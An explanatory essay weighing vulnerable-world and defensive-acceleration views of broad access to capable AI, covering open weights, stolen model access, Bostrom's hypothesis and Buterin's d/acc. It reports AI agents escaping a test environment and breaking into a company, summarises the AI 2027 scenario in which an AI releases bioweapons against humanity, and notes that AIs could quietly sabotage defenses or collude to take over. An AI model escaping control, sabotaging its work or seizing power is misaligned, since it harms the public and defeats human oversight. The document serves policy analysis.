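# Mass Access to Capable AI and Catastrophic Misuse: Vulnerable-World and Defensive-Diffusion Scenarios Compared

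## What mass access means and how the two stories differ

Mass access to capable AI means that almost anyone with modest money can use a highly capable AI model, with or without the developer's consent. An AI model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output after training on enormous quantities of data. Training sets the values of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and few companies can afford to build them.

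Mass access means that a capable model reaches a very large number of people, and researchers disagree about what it leads to. In a vulnerable-world scenario, broad access lets a small group cause catastrophic harm before society can prevent it. The name echoes philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that technology may at some point make devastation the default. In a defensive-diffusion scenario, broad access strengthens defenders sooner or more than attackers. A similar hope underlies d/acc, the "defensive acceleration" programme proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

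### How people reach a model

Most users deal with a closed model, which stays on its developer's computers. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes increasing levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to services that let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. As long as the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it can check who the customer is, filter questions and answers, and close accounts. People do get past these safeguards with cleverly worded requests, called jailbreaks, but the developer can then study and block them.

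An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, on their own machine or a rented one. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. "Open source" is a stricter label that also requires the training code and data, but the difference hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are enough to run the model. A user who runs the model can switch off any filter that sits outside it. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are harder to remove. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protective training can only make removing them more tedious.

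Some people also gain access that nobody granted them. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's security researchers found criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts, stealing the keys to AI services and passing them to resellers. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for what it advertises as unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. Other sellers share pooled accounts among their customers. Poison Claude, a service that researchers at the identity-security company Okta describe in The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), collects accounts that come with free promotional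 credit and charges customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 872 active users. That is a small number, but it covers only one of the services that researchers happened to find.

Stolen accounts and stolen weights pose different problems. The owner of a stolen key can revoke it, and Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because keys were revoked. Stolen weights would be like open weights, except that the thief would have the best models and no reputation to protect. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

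### Why nobody can recall released weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI cannot reverse that release. Hugging Face could delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think such removals deter many casual wrongdoers, but a copy on a private disk still works and its owner can post it elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people with bad intentions have good reason not to.

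The developer also can no longer see how the model is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial substitutes: watermarks in the model's output, fingerprints that let investigators trace a modified copy to its source, and guesses based on the abuse that developers see on comparable closed services. None of them lets anyone monitor the model's use centrally.

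The developer therefore has to judge before release how strangers will use the model after altering it. Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. The permanence of open weights also has a benefit, since no company can take the model away from a hospital or researcher that depends on it.

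### Terms for weighing the danger

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when someone has a model write software that locks a hospital's files for ransom. Intent separates misuse from malfunction. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. This was not misuse, because no person had set out to attack the company.

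Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already had. If a student with a search engine needs a month to write a working attack on an old program, and the same student with a model needs two days, the uplift is the time saved. Its size depends on which tools are used as the baseline. A related measure, marginal risk, compares a new release with the models and tools already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments add up. For example, if ten releases each raised the risk by 5 percent, together they would raise it by 63 percent, even though each increase looked small.

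The offense-defense balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing or absorbing it. If forty dollars of computing finds a way into a company's network, and closing all such ways costs the company forty thousand, the balance heavily favours offense. The idea comes from military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe with applying it to cybersecurity in 2019. Other writers use the same phrase for how much damage attacks do, or for how far the situation tempts states to strike, so two people can seem to disagree about the balance when they are measuring different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews these meanings and favours a narrower question, whether AI shifts the balance and how. That seems right, because attack may have been cheaper than defense for decades,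 and if so, the fact that it is cheaper today tells us little about AI.

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. If a closed model can write working attacks in January and a downloadable one can in September, the lag is eight months. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months for capabilities in general. A head start is the period in which defenders can use a capability that most attackers do not yet have. Ding and Anderson report that in August 2026 Z.AI, a Chinese developer, gave some organisations a version of a head start by alerting them to vulnerabilities in their systems before releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. A long lag gives defenders a head start only if they have the closed model in the meantime and use it. Resold accounts shorten the head start by giving attackers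 access to the closed model.

### One release, told twice

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that finds software flaws better than most professionals do. One program it can examine is a small free library for unpacking compressed files, which two volunteers maintain in the evenings. The library runs in hospital servers, home routers and many of the world's phones, and it has contained a serious flaw for eleven years. Four extortionists download the model on the day of its release.

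In the story where the attackers get there first, the four strip out the model's refusals over a weekend and use it to search for flaws in free software that hospitals use. It finds the flaw on the fifth day. The two volunteers have read about the model, but neither owns a machine that can run it, and nobody has offered to pay for one. On the ninth day the group releases a program that spreads from server to server and locks whatever it reaches. Hospitals in six countries cancel operations. The volunteers publish a fix on the twelfth day, which also shows other criminals where the flaw was. Large hospitals install it within hours, but routers, whose makers rarely send updates, stay vulnerable for months. This patch gap (the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and its being installed on users' machines) allows a second wave of attacks by people who have never found a flaw themselves.

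*Maintainers first.* The four extortionists remove the model's refusals over a weekend and use it to find the flaw on the fifth day, after a fix has already been published. A phone maker that ships the library had used the same model to scan all the free software in its products on the night of the release, and by morning it had a proposed fix. The volunteers checked the fix and published it on the second day. Phones and servers installed it overnight, and routers, whose makers had moved to automatic updates some years earlier, had it by the fourth day. The extortionists get into an abandoned print server at a garden centre, then return to sending fake invoices. The phone maker's scan has also led to fixes for forty lesser flaws. The hospitals paid nothing and are safer than they were a month ago, which makes the scan a defensive public good, a protection that benefits people who did not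 pay for it.

The technology and the flaw are the same in both stories, and the same four criminals find the flaw on the same day. The stories differ in whether anyone with money had a reason to scan the library and in how quickly router makers send out updates. Another assumption in the second story is that the forty lesser flaws stay closed, so scanning permanently improves the library. If programmers add new flaws as fast as the scans remove old ones, the same race begins again with each stronger model, and the defenders have to win it every time.

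None of these assumptions is a fact about the model, and they need not hold in every field. People can't be protected from a new disease as quickly as software can be patched. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases its case on this sort of contrast, arguing that attackers have the advantage because cures for an engineered disease would come long after the disease. It therefore recommends spreading technology that favours defense and holding back technology that favours offense and could do catastrophic harm. A person can consistently accept the second story for software and the first for biology.

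People also tell both stories about models that already exist. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, Andrei Kucharavy, the security lead for the Swiss open model Apertus, sees open models as a way to give defenders tools they can't otherwise get. Maxime Stauffer, who directs the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, thinks open models are largely beneficial for now but that the risks could later outweigh the benefits.

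### Access according to who is asking

In a third family of scenarios, not everyone gets the same model at the same time. Tiered access means giving users different levels of capability according to who they are and what they need it for. Differential access is a form of tiered access that deliberately gives defenders stronger capabilities, or gives them earlier. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes promoting low-risk capabilities to everyone, managing access to moderately risky ones through identity checks and monitoring, and denying the most dangerous by default to all but a few vetted defenders. It includes an imagined case much like the one above, in which the developer of a model that finds software flaws gives it to chosen security researchers and open-source programmers before any wider release. The volunteers would then get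 their head start by design, whereas in the second telling they got it because a phone maker was diligent. Safeguards that treat all users alike also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to understand the break-in of summer 2026, the models blocked its requests and the company fell back on open ones, an engineer there told Swissinfo. Tiers hold back only people who cannot steal an account, build a similar model or download one from a less careful developer.

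### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can run the release twice and compare the results, so the dispute draws on several sorts of evidence that answer different questions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the familiar argument that an attacker needs a single overlooked vulnerability while defenders have to patch every one. This is a good reason to worry, but argument alone can't establish how many vulnerabilities there are or how fast a defender with the same AI model could patch them. A formal model turns an argument's premises into equations, so a reader can change one quantity at a time and see which ones the outcome depends on. For instance, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a break-in as a contest between the speed at which attackers get past layers of defense and the speed at which defenders detect them. The equations don't show how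 AI will change those speeds, and the paper acknowledges that this is hard to say.

Writing a scenario tests whether a chain of events is coherent. It also forces the writer to settle questions that an argument can leave out, such as who pays for the volunteers' computing. But a scenario provides almost no evidence of how likely its events are. Both stories above are coherent, and at most one of them can describe how that fortnight went. Each added detail, such as the six countries or the garden centre, makes a story easier to picture but less probable.

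In a tabletop exercise, officials and company staff play through an invented crisis. They learn things that are hard to learn otherwise, for example that nobody in the room has the authority to take a hospital network offline. But the organisers chose the attack, so its success in the exercise is not evidence that real attackers could carry it out.

Forecasts commit people to numbers that can later be checked. But forecasters build their track records on questions about frequent events that resolve soon, so those records are weaker evidence of how well they can predict a first catastrophe of its kind. Such a forecast is best read as a careful statement of what informed people believe, and it depends somewhat on how the organisers worded the question.

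An uplift study can isolate an AI model's contribution. Researchers give one group the model and another group only a tool such as the internet, then compare how well they do the same task. But the task is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, the participants are volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone, and the model is often out of date by the time the results appear. A study of beginners is also weak evidence about experts, who may gain more or less from the same help.

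Observation, the record of what attackers have done, covers real criminals and the obstacles that stopped them. But it includes only what somebody noticed and reported, and with open-weight models there is no developer in a position to notice. Years without a disaster do count against the claim that the models already released make disaster easy, though they are very weak evidence about much stronger models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far when it warns against mistaking the absence of catastrophic misuse so far for evidence of safety. Governments deciding whether to wait for better observations face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed in the meantime.

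## The argument that broad access makes the world vulnerable

The best-known argument that spreading a powerful technology could be fatal predates today's AI models and hardly mentions AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Balls cannot be put back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than to careful technology policy.

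Bostrom's main illustration is a world of "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons and no non-state group is known to have ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea and somebody would have talked. A ban on glass would have been hard to enforce, because glass was already everywhere. In the version he calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and curious people destroy many cities, and police execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

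### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. Police cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary, so that many pursue money, power or comfort, while a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

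Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. An engineered disease that killed ten million people would ordinarily be called a catastrophe, but Bostrom's threshold for deaths is 120 times higher. Someone can therefore reject the hypothesis and still expect small groups to do terrible things with AI.

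The hypothesis also does not include a date for when the danger arrives, so a decade without catastrophe cannot refute it, and this year's open-weight models may be harmless even if it is true. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Small groups are one case of four

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and misuse by individuals or small groups belongs only to type 1. In type 1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people with apocalyptic motives make devastation extremely likely. In type 2a, powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use destructive power. For example, if the Cold War superpowers could have tracked each other's missile submarines, the one that struck first might have survived, and mutual fear could have started a war. In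 type 2b, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, as would happen with carbon emissions if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Type 0 is an accident that would have happened even in a well-coordinated world. Bostrom illustrates how experts can miscalculate with the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the calculated 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

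Limiting who can use an AI model addresses only type 1. When Bostrom mentions AI as a danger, he has type 2a in mind. For instance, a developer might launch a superintelligent system before it is safe because it fears that a less careful rival will launch first. If only a handful of companies could run capable models, the world might be safer from lone attackers but just as exposed to that race.

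### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization even if it meant great harm to themselves the apocalyptic residual. Their reasons might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what happens. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or over 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each killed 150,000 others, they would reach the 15 percent threshold without having to work together. But they are dangerous only if they are able to act, and broad access to AI could give many more of them that ability.

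Suppose that 1,000 people try to cause a disaster and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success. Any one of them will almost certainly fail. The chance that they all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If each attacker has only a 0.01 percent chance of success, the same calculation gives about a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An AI model that raised each attacker's chance to 0.1 percent would turn an unlikely disaster into a likely one, even though each attacker would still almost certainly fail.

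Nobody knows either number. There is no list of would-be attackers, and there have been far too few attempts to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a model of this kind to estimate how long a technical civilization lasts, given the number of people able to end it and the chance that each does so in a year. It estimates that number of people from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, but publishing a paper is only weak evidence that someone could build a weapon. Because the chance is per year, the total risk grows over time. If a thousand people each have a 0.01 percent chance per year, the risk is about 10 percent over one year and 63 percent over ten.

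The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, so one person's failure tells us nothing about another's. Real attackers would have much in common, perhaps including the AI model, its instructions and the suppliers. Suppose they all use the same method, which has a 90 percent chance of not working at all and a 10 percent chance of giving each attacker a 1 percent chance of success. Each attacker's overall chance is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one success drops from 63 percent to about 10. The average number of successes stays at one, so if the method does work, the world should expect about ten disasters. Attempts can also affect one another. Police learn from foiled plots, and successful attacks give other people the idea, which is why Bostrom expects imitators after a first attack.

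The same arithmetic applies to releasing a model. Bostrom notes that when enough people can each publish a dangerous secret, somebody probably will, even if publishing is very unwise. If ten developers hold equally dangerous models and each has a 10 percent chance of posting the weights, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent.

### Weapons of intermediate difficulty

A technology's danger depends on both how hard it is to use and how much harm one use does. Bostrom imagines "moderately easy nukes", a technology that would let five semi-skilled people build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. He then imagines that five such people could instead spend a year making a disease that kills billions after a single release. In that case, he thinks civilization would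 probably fall within a few years, because only one group would need to succeed.

We can imagine a bomb that is harder to make than the battery-and-glass bomb but easier than a real nuclear weapon, needing only uranium straight from the mine and some ordinary explosives. Uranium is much rarer than glass, so governments could seize the mines and ban nuclear power, and individuals would seldom get hold of any. But there are deposits on several continents, and almost any state that wanted a bomb could have one. Some bombs would go off in civil wars. Rich countries would search every ship, trade less and perhaps rule weaker countries as the old empires did. The world would be grim but not necessarily devastated, because poor countries would lack the missiles and long-range aircraft to deliver their bombs, which would give everyone some time to adapt.

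Vulnerability therefore comes in degrees. An AI model could make a rare kind of attack several times more common without being a black ball, and that would still be good reason to regret its release. Bostrom also points out that a black-ball technology may at first require specialised equipment and training, so screening the staff of certain laboratories would help for a few years. If AI provides the training to anyone who asks, that period gets shorter.

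### Bostrom's four remedies and the price of them

Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world could be stabilized, and he considers four ways to do it: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and global governance. He thinks stopping technology altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster. But he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first.

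Changing people's motives would reduce the risk less than one might expect. A black-ball technology might let an ordinary person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to several hundred or more. Halving the residual, the group of people who would use the technology this way, prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That is a small part of the range, and Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

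This leaves policing and governance. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software monitors the recordings, and human officers step in when it detects something suspicious. Every country would have to take part, because a single state that opted out could shelter the person who releases the disease. Bostrom therefore thinks that some vulnerabilities also require global governance.

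Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots suppress revolt, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make everybody bland and guarded. He also acknowledges that a world government under the sway of a bad ideology might end political progress for good. He doesn't say whether the gains outweigh these dangers. In the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online essay critical of Bostrom, one reader defends him by saying he considers mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. That is a little too generous, because Bostrom prescribes similar surveillance for a world where individuals can destroy one city each. He also argues that the system may have to be built in advance, since the warning could come only hours or days ahead. He admits that a society that built it early would take on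 some risk of tyranny whether or not a black ball ever appeared.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković, argues that creeping surveillance could add to the number of attackers it is supposed to stop. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, which is therefore not a fixed set of people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The example is fictional, and he does not measure how many real terrorists fit the pattern. But he identifies a real gap in the arithmetic, which takes the number of attackers as given however governments behave.

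Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that society can identify the black balls and avoid developing them. This seems more useful than treating each invention as a surprise. But Bostrom warns that risk assessment can produce dangerous information, and a good map would also help anyone looking for a black ball.

### Few attackers, scarce skills and better defenses

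One objection is that very few people want mass death. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or a change of policy. Killing billions would not get it for them, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and probably less competent. This is a good reason to doubt figures like one in a million, but some people do want mass death. Bostrom cites al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that many terrorists are relatively well educated, and that unskilled, disturbed individuals might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier. But he also calls these individuals unpredictable and irrational, and such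 people may not be able to carry out months of careful laboratory work.

Skill and materials may also stay scarce. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. Groups with murderous aims have existed for a long time, and none has come close to Bostrom's threshold. That could be because mass killing is harder than it looks, because the people who want it are incompetent, or because the police are good at stopping them. A capable model might make up for incompetence, but it would not make the police less effective. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, another online essay, quotes Amodei's warning that a model could walk someone through making a biological weapon step by step. Experiments are needed to show whether models can do this for beginners. Materials are a stronger barrier because a model can't supply them, but how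 strong depends partly on policy. Bostrom proposes having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines.

Bostrom's argument allows for the fact that defenses improve too. He says a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable, and he worries about technologies that would favor destruction however far science advances. Amodei and *Superintelligence Strategy* both argue that attackers have the advantage in biology. Even if a few people among many users would attack, that doesn't show that attackers have the advantage in other fields. Supporters of broad access would rather "armor the sheep" by giving defenders the same models.

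## The argument that broad access arms defenders

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin contrasts "armor the sheep" with hunting down all the wolves. Hunting wolves means finding and stopping would-be attackers, and if a government takes it far enough, it becomes the universal surveillance that Bostrom considers. Armoring sheep means making attacks fail no matter who launches them, for example by filtering the air in buildings or writing software with fewer flaws. Buterin thinks hunting wolves can't work in a world with no single dominant power. He also thinks a powerful AI could take over a central defense system and use it to attack.

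### Defensive acceleration

Buterin had been making the wider case since November 2023 under the name d/acc. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm, but he argues that some technologies make the world safer much more reliably than others, and that people seeking profit won't pick them out. He points to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed a treaty. But the ozone layer thinned slowly enough for people to notice and respond, while a new disease might leave them only weeks.

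The d in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which Bostrom also favors. "Decentralized" and "democratic" mean that protection should not depend on trusting whoever is in charge. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains the combination by describing what happens when parts of it are missing. If people decentralize power but neglect defense, everyone stays exposed to catastrophe, or to a ruler who offers protection from it and never gives up power. If they build defenses but put one authority in control, that authority may itself do the damage. He cites the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If they try to stop technology, whoever cheats will get ahead.

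Buterin also links easy defense to freedom. He argues that Switzerland could sustain its unusually free politics partly because mountains protected it, while people on the Eurasian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. These cases explain why he sees easy defense as a substitute for strong government, but a few favourable examples don't test the theory or show whether the balance between attack and defense in a given field lasts.

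He sorts defensive technologies into four groups:

- Large-scale physical defense includes local solar power, local food production and satellite internet. Buterin's reason is that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from the blasts.
- Biological defense includes air filters, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, cheap tests, and vaccines that people could make locally and spray up their own noses.
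- Cyber defense includes secure chips in phones, browsers that wall programs off from the rest of the computer, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact about themselves (such as holding a valid passport) without revealing anything else.
- Information defense covers cases where reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is, as with misinformation. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows users a correction when people across the political spectrum approve it.

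Few of the defenses in d/acc are AI models. Broad access to AI matters to d/acc because AI can help people build the other defenses, because a model on your own computer can work for you alone, and because widely spread models make it harder for one owner to get far ahead. But in 2023 Buterin doubted that a world of many rival AIs would stay balanced, because his experience with Ethereum suggested that balance takes constant work. The share of the Ethereum network running its most popular program fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent, and he credits deliberate effort, not the market. In 2025 he wrote that dismissing open-source AI was becoming riskier, but he would not say that speeding up frontier AI is good just because it is done in the open.

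People who cite d/acc in favour of releasing every model's weights therefore go further than Buterin does. He described a similar pattern in a 2024 podcast interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that when he praises something, people in Ethereum tend to redescribe whatever they were already doing as part of his vision.

### Where Buterin accepts limits

In the same interview, Buterin said the two objections he heard most were that nobody had explained who would pay for the defenses, and that they would arrive too late if dangerous AI was five years away instead of fifty. He addressed the second objection in *d/acc*, asking which regulations he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

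His first choice is liability, letting people sue for the damage. He would start with users, because they decide exactly what the AI does. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, so he would also accept liability for developers and companies that offer a model as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

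Of these suggestions, holding owners liable for their hijacked servers is the most useful against human misuse. Someone who plans to kill thousands of people doesn't fear a lawsuit, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn who used it. But the owner of a hijacked server is easy to find and usually has money. Liability would give hospitals and network operators a reason to demand routers that update themselves.

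If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would authorize every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

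This scheme would do little about models people have already downloaded. It does not restrict consumer hardware, and Buterin told 80,000 Hours that regulators could also exempt any model that runs on it. The exemption would protect users' privacy, but it would also cover the models an attacker can run at home. A pause would at least delay stronger models. Both measures would only give defenses more time to spread. Buterin calls them temporary stopgaps because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

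### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with the blogger Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 pursues its own goals. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. This is not misuse, because the attacker is the AI. But the dispute over the scenario was about whether defenders with similar technology could blunt such an attack, and people who fear human attackers need to answer the same question.

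In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin mainly objects that the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's stay roughly where they are. He finds this inconsistent, since the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, sensors and filters in buildings.

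Buterin lists several biological defenses already in development. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps clean the air. Passive tests could detect an infection within hours, and other sensors could spot a virus nobody has seen before. Treatments could strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once. Buterin estimates that together these would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. He doesn't expect humans to win cleanly, and admits that his argument leaves out some threats, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and tiny killer drones. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking.

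On software, Buterin expects defenders to win in the end. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug finder will find many bugs, but once everybody has one, developers will run it on their code before releasing it and leave the attacker little to find. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool and which assumes the best security techniques. This is thin support, partly because the rate could halve while the amount of code tripled, leaving 50% more bugs than before. Buterin expects programmers to use most of their gains to write more code, except for the software that keeps people alive. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

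On persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI that checks what other AIs tell them. He mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. Since giving everyone such a tool would take too long, he says it may be enough to reach politicians, civil servants and programmers at the companies involved.

All these defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities, not puppets of Consensus-1, must control physical security around the world. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all the other countries' defenses and disable them at once. It also must not control information so completely that nobody wants to bother with defense.

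In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with his replies. He thinks the first precondition fails because, in his scenario, the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their rivals by 2029, so nearly all new technology comes from AIs that are working together against humanity. He thinks a trustworthy AI even six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson replied in a comment that six months is short compared with the years it takes to change physical infrastructure. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario and that Buterin's defenses might prevent a sudden total victory. But he doesn't think they would be enough to win the war that followed, since a country like France might protect its power grid from hackers and still face an army of robots.

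Abram Demski made a related objection, that the AIs would be building the defenses and could quietly build them badly. Lukas Finnveden added that several untrustworthy AIs might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

### Human attackers have no such lead

These objections mostly don't apply when the attackers are people. The four extortionists who downloaded a model are behind by the length of the diffusion lag, not six months ahead, and the phone maker's model is not secretly helping them. Buterin's preconditions also nearly hold, since a small gang doesn't run the police or control the news. It could disable many countries' defenses at once only if those defenses all relied on the same flawed software.

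His point about deterrence gets weaker, however, because Consensus-1 has a great deal to lose from a failed attack, while the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may not care what they lose. If several hundred of them tried, at least one would probably get through a defense that stops 99 attacks in 100.

The replies about how slowly people adopt defenses apply equally when the attackers are human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked in the comments on Kokotajlo's post why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots were encouraging. He also pointed out that even Covid had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. Both examples count against the idea that people build defenses as soon as they are possible, though neither proves that defenses always come late. A commenter called Viliam guessed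 that less than 1 percent of the population would be prepared for a biological attack, but that counts only people who prepare on their own, not, for example, pupils protected by a filter in their school's ventilation.

Kokotajlo himself objected to "armor the sheep" as a general rule. He prefers armor where it's available, but he notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because making everybody wear body armor isn't feasible. This seems right, and it helps show where Buterin's approach fits. Body armor costs money, is uncomfortable every day, and protects only people who decide to wear it, while filters and automatic software updates mostly work without anyone having to decide.

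Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin about open source, and he accepted that slower AI progress would leave more room for defenses. Yonathan Arbel was less sure about open source. He pointed to the many "uncensored" open models whose safeguards people have removed, and thought the next big advance might need only a small cluster of rented computers, in which case attackers would not lag behind.

### Eighteen-fold, if everyone is covered

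The size of Buterin's biological claim depends on how many people the defenses reach. A disease's reproduction number is how many people one infected person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. If defenses push the number below one, an outbreak shrinks and dies out. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, that prompt testing and quarantine could cut it threefold, and that a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together that is

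4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Buterin concludes that these defenses would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Epidemiologists usually put the reproduction number of measles at about 12 to 18. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.7 to 1.0, so the defenses would barely be enough. If they cut transmission only tenfold, the low end of his range, measles would still spread.

The three numbers are rough illustrations, and the one for air is uncertain even by Buterin's own account. In the 80,000 Hours interview he imagined a plague with a reproduction number of 18 and said that filtering the air might cut that to nine or less. A cut to nine would be a twofold reduction, not fourfold. The three measures together would then reduce transmission ninefold, and measles would keep spreading even if everyone had all of them.

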